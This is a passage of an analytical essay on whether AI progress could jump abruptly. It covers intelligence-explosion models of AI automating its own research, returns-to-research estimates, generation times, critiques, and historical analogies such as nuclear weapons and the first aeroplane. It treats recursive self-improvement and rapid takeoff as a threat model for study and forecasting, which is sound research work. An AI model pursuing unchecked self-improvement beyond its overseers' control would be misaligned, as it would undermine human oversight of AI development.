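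Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same history. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do, and infers that a new approach would also mature quickly. He admits that he has no experience training language models and that the analogy isn't strong evidence.

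Byrnes's forecast, if correct, would mean a large jump. If language models needed a thousand times GPT-4's computing power to match a human, and his algorithm needed only a thousandth of GPT-4's, the algorithm would be a million times more efficient. But the transformer is a poor precedent for such a gain. Its advantage was smallest on small computers, where Byrnes expects the decisive work to happen, and the biggest developers gained the most from it.

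### Reasoning models

Developers have since found another large source of gains in using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them when the answer passes an automatic check. Forethought thinks this was probably the largest single jump in AI performance in the last few years. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes should have counted it, because it let models do advanced mathematics and complicated programming that had been far out of reach.

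Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training, though the models cost much more to run. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, a tenfold increase takes a little over a year and a half. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. This is consistent with a new method making the trend steeper, but it doesn't by itself show a large jump.

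The gain probably depends on scale here too. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from rewards, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much sooner than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

Byrnes had already allowed for this kind of training when he predicted that language models would never reach AGI. If they start running large projects for months without human help, he will have been wrong about them, though a better algorithm could still exist. Early evidence in his favour is harder to find, since he expects the new approach to look unimpressive until very late in its development. The best sign would be a small system that learned without imitating human text and could teach itself unfamiliar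 jobs that the largest language models couldn't do. If getting from that system to human level still took years of work, Greenblatt would have been right about the pace.

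## AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the older arguments for an abrupt change, unlike Byrnes's forecast, depend on AI improving itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good implicitly assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building a better successor.

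In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that people have no experience of anything like AI that speeds up AI research, because nobody can read the source code of their own brain or make copies of themselves to experiment on. He imagines an AI with roughly human abilities whose developers can make its brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have more brainpower than went into designing it, so it could design something substantially smarter. He had written about this at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he used historical observations to put lower bounds on how much ability a given investment produces.

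AI Impacts adds that the loop could begin once AI reaches human level in AI development alone, perhaps well before anyone considers it human-level in general. But the group rejects the argument, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It knew of no strong reason to expect this loop to be an exception, though it thought candidates probably existed. It says the argument could become strong if someone found such a reason, or if quantitative models based on how the relevant variables currently affect each other suggested very fast growth in intelligence.

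The best precedent for an intelligence explosion is the feedback loop between human population and technology, which transformed the world but took a very long time and eventually weakened. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that human population had grown faster and faster over the last million years, at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a famous model from 1960 in which continued growth of this kind would have made the population infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

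### The chain reaction and the mediocre AI

Christiano replies, as he does to most arguments for a jump, that a weaker version will come first, in this case AI that is only mediocre at improving itself. Yudkowsky answers by comparing AI to an atomic pile, where the reaction dies away at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations at 1.001. For AI, the factor would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. An AI with a factor slightly above one would take off, even if it were nearly identical to an earlier AI with a factor slightly below one that did not.

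A feedback loop with a factor below one still amplifies human work. If human researchers supply one unit of improvement and each unit leads to *k* more, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *k*). That makes 10 units when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. So AI that was mediocre at improving AI would already speed up progress, and the speedup would grow as *k* approached one. Christiano expects roughly this. But if a single new model raised *k* from 0.9 to 1.1, the only warning would be the earlier tenfold amplification.

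The multiplication factor also doesn't determine by itself how fast the process runs. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If an AI took an hour to produce each improved version of itself, growing 22,000-fold at a factor of 1.001 would take about 14 months. If each version took six months to design and train, the same growth would take 5,000 years. The neutron example shows that a small difference in design can decide whether a process takes off, but a sudden takeoff also requires short generations or a factor well above one.

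Yudkowsky argues that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time by evolution's standards, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He infers that an AI might go from mediocre to great self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour. But this inference assumes a fixed ratio between the speeds of AI development and evolution, and nothing in the human case tells us what that ratio is.

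### How the growth model works

Most recent attempts to put numbers on the loop start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, the rate of progress depends on the research effort *R* and the current level of technology *A*:

rate of progress = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most one, and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so if research effort stays the same, the percentage growth in *A* slows as *A* rises. With human researchers, steady growth requires a growing workforce.

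Suppose AI does the research on a fixed number of computers, and *A* measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth in *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up, and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. This happens when the returns to research, λ/β, are above one. These returns are the number of times research capacity doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

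If researchers never duplicate work, so that λ is one, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, where *r* is the returns. Duplication would make successive doublings more alike. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

| Returns | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten, a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
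| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 10 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Returns of 1.07 count as an explosion in these models, because efficiency would become infinite after about 23 years if nothing stopped it. But such an explosion can be slow. A thousandfold gain would take 8.2 years, not much less than the ten years it would take without acceleration.

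Returns of 2 come much closer to the kind of acceleration that AI Impacts said might look like a jump. Each doubling is only somewhat faster than the last, but more than six of the ten happen in the final twelve months, so someone who measured efficiency once a year would see a jump.

The starting speed matters as well as the returns, because all the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If there were enough automated researchers for the first doubling to take only three months, a thousandfold gain at returns of 1.07 would take about two years.

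### Efficiency and capability

The simple model treats a large enough number of weak researchers as equivalent to a great one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

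Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into many tasks. He calls the share of tasks that AI can do its capability, and the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power its efficiency. The tasks complement each other, so doing some very fast only partly makes up for doing others slowly. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the same computers have to do more and more work. An intelligence explosion needs returns above one on both measures, and its speed depends on the lower of the two.

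He estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of AI systems' efficiency by the growth rate of leading AI companies' staff. At a fixed level of performance, AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In continuous terms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the estimated returns are 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

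The capability estimate takes more steps because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. He uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from data on how long tasks take people that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. After allowing for how the tasks complement each other, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

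He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Both returns were above one in 49% of them, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, much of which is poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

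Efficiency growth is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. The central figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Taken separately, three of them would give returns of 1.36, 1.15 and 1.07. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues' work on language models, would give only about 0.1, and it counts only the improvements that don't depend on scale.

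Tadepalli gives this last estimate a weight of one sixth, but it arguably deserves more, because his explosion happens on a fixed stock of computers. If most past gains came from methods that work better on larger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many of those gains might not continue once the computers stop growing. On the other hand, his preferred estimate, which gets half the weight, comes from the falling cost of running finished models. That cost is closer to what determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

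The capability estimate has a larger margin but rests on weak evidence. The figure for how much work each doubling automates is based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Nobody has measured how well progress on one research task can substitute for progress on another, so Tadepalli borrows a figure from a model of the whole economy. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 if either input is at the bottom of its range, and to about 0.5 if both are.

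In Tadepalli's model, computers run AI researchers but not experiments, although a shortage of computers for experiments could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion. An AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count in the model only as more efficient at that task. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated AI research, where many forecasts of an explosion begin.

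### Other estimates and the need for experiments

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from full automation in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and put the returns to software research between 1 and 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision. Tadepalli compares these with figures from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) for computer chess, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) for computer vision and language models. The last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic as before for each central estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes a year.

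| Estimate | Returns | Range | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 21 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.5 years |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | 10 to 2.5 years |

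Most of the central estimates are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above one. Chess and computer vision may also be poor guides to research on general-purpose AI.

These figures don't settle whether AI researchers could make progress without more computers to experiment on. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When they counted all the computing power that companies use for research, the elasticity was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computers. When they looked at experiments on the scale of the largest models, it was about zero. In that case researchers need computers in fixed proportion, and a million new AI researchers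 would spend most of their time waiting for computers.

These two results are very far apart, and whether an explosion happens may depend on which is closer to the truth. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, AI researchers could get a lot done on existing hardware. If small experiments often mislead, as they might when a method's value depends on scale, the number of large experiments would limit progress. Giving experiments even a modest role changes the central forecast. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply that research inputs grow by about 1.15 a year when computing power is counted as an input. Dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by that number gives efficiency returns of 0.8, which is below the threshold.

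### How long a cycle takes

AI companies improve their systems in steps, but the growth models treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time", and thinks people who model intelligence explosions have neglected it.

He illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

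Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generations that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink quickly enough, because they add up to two years. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, and bigger improvements in each generation can't make up for this. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never reaches infinity.

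He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades. The quick loops would soon run out of improvements if the slow ones stood still. He finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a very fast exponential once the generations couldn't get any shorter, and level off at some ceiling. The training data or the type of hardware might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself.

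A minimum doubling time rules out a literal singularity but not very rapid change. If the doublings of computer speed in Solomonoff's model could never take less than three months, the first ten would take five and a quarter years instead of just under four. After that, computers would still get 16 times faster every year.

Ord also observes that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. They measure how efficiently AI can do research at a given level, but not how much more intelligent it becomes. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. But AI Impacts asked for a model of growing intelligence, which these models don't directly provide.

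### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

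He thinks the existing evidence covers too short a period. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, and gave Alan Turing's early work on computers as an example. But a single success at the very beginning of a field is weak evidence that progress stays that easy. The same objection applies to the newer estimates of returns, which cover about a decade of research and assume that returns stay constant after that. They would support a forecast of a few quick doublings better than one of a millionfold gain, though a few quick doublings could still matter a great deal.

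Thorstad also objects that good ideas get harder to find. He cites Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because companies put much more labour and capital into the research. He says AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

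The growth model already accounts for ideas getting much harder to find, and Thorstad's own example doesn't fit his conclusion very well. Research effort had to rise about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, for chips to keep improving at the same rate, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. By Tadepalli's method, that means returns of about five. Progress would therefore have accelerated if better chips had supplied the research effort themselves, although they couldn't have supplied the factories.

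Another of Thorstad's objections concerns bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Mines, power stations and chip plants take time to build, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms. These constraints are a strong argument against an explosion that depends on better hardware. They matter less for one that comes from better software on existing computers, the kind Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson model. Even there, if a tenth of the research can't be sped up, the overall speed-up could be limited to about ten times. That would rule out anything like infinite growth, but would still fit ten years of AI progress into one.

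Finally, Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, such as in the ratings of chess and Go programs. If intelligence behaves like these ratings, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far faster than it ever has. Ord replies that such ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. In chess, each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds rise exponentially. The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential depending on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

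Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is a candidate. But Ord cautions that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do one fairly narrow range of computer tasks without ever failing.

### What researchers expect

According to Thorstad, a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the idea of an intelligence explosion. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts provides some indirect evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

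A gap of 69 years is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion soon after machines reach human level. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but vastly superhuman AI would probably speed that up too. The wording of the questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, too little to explain the gap. Most likely, many researchers either don't expect an explosion or didn't think about one when they answered. The survey is a weak guide to current opinion, because most of the data on AI's role in AI research is newer than it.

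### AI's share of AI research in 2026

Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their report for the research organisation RAND, call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of a possible discontinuity. They suggest that planners rethink their longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. As Tadepalli describes, the company sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far each was automated. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude wrote a much larger share of the company's code, more than 80% of what was merged in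 May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

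Tadepalli's model gives a rough upper limit on how much automating a given share of tasks could speed up research, assuming unlimited computing power and people doing the remaining tasks. With 26% of tasks fully automated, research capacity could reach about 2.2 times what the staff would manage alone. At 50% the limit is about 6 times, and at 90% about 370 times. If research needed every task in fixed proportion, the limits would be only 1.4, 2 and 10 times. Anthropic's actual speed-up should be below the limit for 26%, since its people still supervise the work and its computing power is limited.

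On either assumption, a steady rise in AI's share of research tasks would have modest effects for some time. Most of the possible gain would come late, as AI took over the last human tasks. This partly supports Yudkowsky's view, although people who tracked AI's share would see it rising.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency and may provide better measurements. According to Tadepalli, they focus on directly measuring how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others. Tadepalli instead derives those responses from a model of tasks, which lets him make more use of historical data but requires more assumptions.

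### Whether AI Impacts' condition is met

Researchers have now built quantitative models of this feedback loop from data on current AI, and most of their central estimates imply that progress would accelerate. AI Impacts' statement that it knew of no strong argument for treating the loop as exceptional is therefore out of date. The observation that feedback loops rarely take over the world no longer seems enough to dismiss this one.

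But the condition was that models suggest *very fast* growth in intelligence, and this is only partly met so far. Returns just above one produce gentle acceleration unless the first doublings are already very fast. Returns near two would produce something close to a jump, but they are towards the upper end of the estimates, and those estimates mostly ignore the need for experiments. There is also little evidence that the loop would last long.

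The most useful evidence would come from inside the AI companies. The condition would be met if AI took over most of their research and efficiency started to double every few months without a matching increase in computers. If AI came to do well over half of the work but efficiency kept improving at its old pace, AI Impacts' original verdict would look right after all.

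## Whether the first human-level AI would start far above earlier systems

The AI that sets off an intelligence explosion might already be far ahead of earlier systems. AI Impacts calls this argument "starting high". It begins with the zero-to-one jumps that the group leaves out of its base rate. The first roller coaster took the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but, as AI Impacts points out, it also took the most joy ever caused by a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. If an invention can start trends more interesting than a count of itself, we can't use the record of jumps in existing trends to estimate how large those first steps usually are. These steps can't be measured in years of past progress, because there was none, so "high" means high enough to matter to society.

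The catalogue's example is the first aeroplane, which didn't fly far, fast or high but was 40 feet wide. Nobody had worked up to that width by building narrower aeroplanes first. Hardly anyone cares how wide aeroplanes are, but if an unimportant trait can start at a high level, perhaps an important one can too.

AI Impacts gives three reasons why AGI might be especially likely to start far above earlier systems. First, AGI would be the first of an unusually novel class of things, so it might begin progress on measures where there has been none. Second, fully developed AGI would far exceed our present abilities, so even a minimal version might have unusually large effects. Third, AGI might not come in versions that work but work badly. AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the basis for this third reason well enough to explain it, but guesses that AGI might need so few insights that anyone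 with a partial version would soon have a full one, or that the precursors might be useless, just as half a word processor would be.

### Why a broader measure should jump too

AI Impacts' main reply is that any new trait that mattered would also affect some broader measure with a history. Suppose the first AGI had an ability that no earlier system had, and that it revolutionized the economy. Its owners would suddenly become much better at turning resources into profit, which people have been trying to do for a very long time. The ordinary, low base rate of jumps applies to that measure. The group thinks this is why the high starts that come to mind concern things like width.

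The reply limits how likely an important high start can be. If every such start makes an established broad measure jump, then an important high start can't be more likely than such a jump. For example, if the ability to make a profit had a 1% chance of jumping in the relevant decade, a high start that affected it would have at most a 1% chance. This limit holds only if one chooses the measure beforehand. If a jump in any of twenty independent measures would count, each with a 1% chance, the limit rises to 18%.

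AI Impacts concludes that no technology is likely to start high on an interesting measure, and that AGI doesn't seem especially likely to. It would find the argument more compelling if someone found a technology that started high on something important without moving any broader measure. It would also reconsider if historical data showed that valuable technologies tend to start high or cause jumps, or if someone found better reasons to expect this of AGI.

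### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons look like a promising counterexample. Weight for weight, they were thousands of times as powerful as any earlier explosive, but they weren't obviously a cheaper way to blow things up. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives these rough costs, in 2014 dollars, for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
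|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, production only | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, with development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The $111,000 comes from dividing the cost of the wartime Manhattan Project, about $20 billion, by the total yield of nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. The production figure rests on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off that the bomb cost about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 money.

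These figures slightly favor conventional explosives, because the costs given for them include only the explosive itself. There is also no long series of earlier prices, so AI Impacts couldn't have measured a jump in cost-effectiveness even if there had been one. It concludes only that a surprising improvement in explosive power per dollar seems unlikely.

Energy per dollar is only a rough measure of what an air force wants, though. Grace (2015) guesses in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress usually gets smoother as a measure gets closer to what people care about, but says nuclear weapons may be an exception. A nuclear bomb needs only one plane, while the equivalent in small bombs needs many, and the planes and their crews seem to cost much more than the bombs.

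The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of bombing in World War II, estimated that matching the atomic bombs' damage with conventional weapons would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs at Hiroshima and 125 bombers carrying 1,200 tons at Nagasaki. Damage per aircraft had therefore risen more than a hundredfold.

The change looks much less abrupt by other measures of destruction. The Hiroshima bomb flattened a little over four square miles, while the first great fire raid on Tokyo, in March 1945, had burned fifteen. In July 1945 bombers dropped 42,700 tons of bombs on Japan, about thirteen times the 3,300 tons that could have done the same damage as both atomic bombs. The Nagasaki bomb replaced 124 additional flights. Even excluding development costs, it saved money only if each flight, including its bombs, would have cost more than about $2.7 million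 in 2014 dollars.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as fire-bombing, even including development costs, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times as cost-effective by 1950. He measures effectiveness by deaths and assumes about 100,000 per bomb. The Survey gives roughly that number for the two cities together, so the first bombs may have been about half as cost-effective relative to fire-bombing as he thought.

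A commenter on his post thought cost was the wrong measure and suggested using the time needed to destroy a target instead. Conventional bombing took whole campaigns to do what a nuclear weapon could do in one mission. Others doubted that this advantage gave the United States as much power as it seems to. It was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it had few of them and had to deliver them in slow bombers that the new jet fighters could have shot down.

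Nuclear weapons are therefore an imperfect counterexample, because some broader measures did jump, including damage per aircraft. Explosive power per unit of weight was also an old measure, so it didn't start from zero. But nuclear weapons do show a weakness in AI Impacts' reply. Explosive power per dollar is a sensible broad measure, yet someone tracking it would have noticed nothing special in 1945. The broad measure that would jump with AGI might be just as hard to identify beforehand, and it might not be profit.

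### Why the first atomic bomb wasn't feeble

Part of the explanation is physical. In the table that Grace (2015) uses in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the best chemical fuel, hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the weakest nuclear source, decaying tritium, stores about 584,000. Nothing lies in between, so explosives couldn't move gradually from chemical to nuclear energy.

This gap isn't enough to guarantee a high start, because people could have made very poor use of nuclear energy at first. Grace points out that jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat piston cars were only slightly faster, though they then improved more quickly. She argues that nuclear weapons couldn't start in the same way, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so anything much worse than a powerful bomb wouldn't have exploded.

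A commenter replied that one can make almost arbitrarily small nuclear weapons. The American Davy Crockett, for example, had the force of only 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so weight for weight it was still around 400 times as powerful as TNT. A weaker bomb also wouldn't have been much use as a cheap first step because, as Christiano notes, making nuclear weapons weaker or less reliable doesn't really make them cheaper.

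Grace suggests that the lack of weak versions of the bomb could partly explain the enormous spending. If shops sold toothpaste only by the bucket, people would buy buckets and think them a good deal, but they wouldn't if they could also buy tubes. The war probably raised the cost too, since the United States was willing to pay a great deal to get the bomb sooner, which would partly explain why the first bombs were no bargain. Enriching uranium by several methods at once accounted for about half the cost of the Manhattan Project, and other countries' later projects were much cheaper.

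The first nuclear weapons were far more powerful than chemical explosives, but they had only about a thousandth of the power by weight that nuclear weapons would reach within fifteen years. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosives were 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful in 1960. So a high ceiling doesn't tell us much about the starting point, which in this case depended on the critical mass and the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions. Anyone who expects the first AGI to start high because mature AGI would be so powerful still needs to identify comparable factors that would make it start high.

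### The first powered flight

The aeroplane changed the world enormously too, but the first one performed poorly on almost every measure that mattered. The National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer* describes the Wright brothers' machine as the first powered, heavier-than-air machine to make a controlled, sustained flight with a pilot aboard. Its first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. Another page titled *1903 Wright Flyer* gives the best flight that day as 852 feet in 59 seconds, which is about 10 miles an hour over the ground.

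The museum's description needs all its qualifications because earlier aircraft had met parts of it. Balloons had been carrying people for over a century, and pilots had made controlled flights in gliders. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown a steam-powered model for more than half a mile with nobody aboard. The number of machines that met the whole description went from zero to one in 1903, but this didn't let anyone travel faster, farther or more cheaply.

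Even the catalogue's example of width is less clear than it seems, because the Wrights' aircraft grew wider in steps. They built three full-sized gliders, about 17, 22 and 32 feet wide, before the 1903 Flyer. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* gives the Flyer's wingspan as 40.34 feet and describes the wind-tunnel models and gliders that led up to the design. Width "started" at 40 feet only if one counts from when the Wrights added an engine.

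Flight speed rose fairly smoothly afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump between 1903 and 1976 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Fairey Delta 2 made that jump, equal to 19 years of progress, in 1956.

Nuclear weapons and aeroplanes therefore support opposite conclusions, and two cases can't establish a trend. AI Impacts says it knows of no general tendency for important technologies to begin with larger jumps, but it hasn't searched for one. When it wrote the catalogue, it had documented jumps produced by four technologies: nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. It considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important.

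### Half-finished versions

A word processor with half the features can still be very useful, as early ones were, but one with half its lines of code deleted probably won't run. The comparison supports a high start for human-level AI only if an unfinished AI is like the program with missing code, because its developers would then have nothing useful until they were nearly done.

Today's AI systems are mostly incomplete in the second way. If developers stop training a neural network halfway, it usually still works, but less well. Developers can also train a small version of a design before paying for a large one, and customers can choose between cheap and expensive models. In Grace's terms, AI comes in tubes as well as buckets. If AGI is a larger or better-trained network of the same kind, its developers should have a long series of weaker versions that already do useful work.

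AI Impacts offers a different reason to think that lesser AGIs are possible. If an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are examples of a lesser one. They also show that a mind can reach human level without promptly going far beyond it. The usual explanation is that brains have limited hardware, whereas an AI's owners could buy more computers. So humans show that modest general intelligence can exist, but not that a machine would stay at that level for long.

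The argument that AGI's precursors would be useless is stronger if AGI needs an undiscovered algorithm that looks unimpressive until late in its development, as Byrnes expects. Even then, developers might have some warning, because they might know the new approach was improving before it led to useful products.

### An early invention or a refinement

People who expect a jump sometimes reply that progress comes in larger steps when a technology is first invented than when it is later refined. Getting an aeroplane to fly more than a few miles took some large steps, while each year's new airliner is only slightly better than the last. AI Impacts' history of jumps includes many improvements to established products, so it may understate how much progress comes at once when a technology is new. On this view, AGI would arrive early in its own development, soon after a few key discoveries.

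The airspeed records don't fit this very well, since their one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress came 53 years after the first flight. But this way of measuring jumps is bad at detecting early ones, because it needs an established trend to compare them with. Nuclear weapons fit better, since another large step, the hydrogen bomb, came soon after the first.

How much this reply helps depends on whether AGI would be an early invention or a refinement. When AI Impacts published the catalogue in 2018, most AI systems did one narrow job, so it was natural to think of AGI as completely new. Language models now do many kinds of intellectual work in a single system. AGI would also be the latest entry, not the first, on measures such as the length of task an AI can complete and the income it earns. These changes weaken novelty, the first of AI Impacts' three reasons.

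If AGI grows out of these models, it may not have a clear first example. Developers would release a series of systems, each able to do somewhat more of what people do, and critics would disagree about which one deserved the name. The count of AGIs would still go from zero to one at some point, but only because someone drew a line there. A system that had just crossed the line would be about as far ahead of its predecessor as any other new model. If AGI comes from a new principle, the reply about early inventions is much stronger, although a new principle can also barely work at first, as with the aeroplane.

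One could look for evidence of such a high start before AGI exists. It looks less likely if new kinds of AI system usually enter near the level of the best existing ones and then improve faster, as jet cars did. It would look more likely if a new kind of system moved far ahead of its rivals after its earlier versions had been useless.

### What exists and what outsiders see

A new system can also seem to start high because the public never saw its weaker predecessors. OpenAI has kept several models from the public for months. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* but released only a much smaller version, and it didn't release the full model until November. In June 2020 it gave selected users access to GPT-3 through a private trial, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) states that GPT-4 finished training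 in August 2022, seven months before its release. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, running on an older model, it already had a considerably better one.

A constant delay between private and public models doesn't create a jump. If public models are always nine months behind, the public trend has the same shape as the private one, nine months later. The public trend jumps when the delay shrinks. If a company that had been releasing its models a year late suddenly published its newest one, outsiders would see an extra year of progress at once. Delays of this length can't produce anything like a ten-year jump while progress continues at its usual rate.

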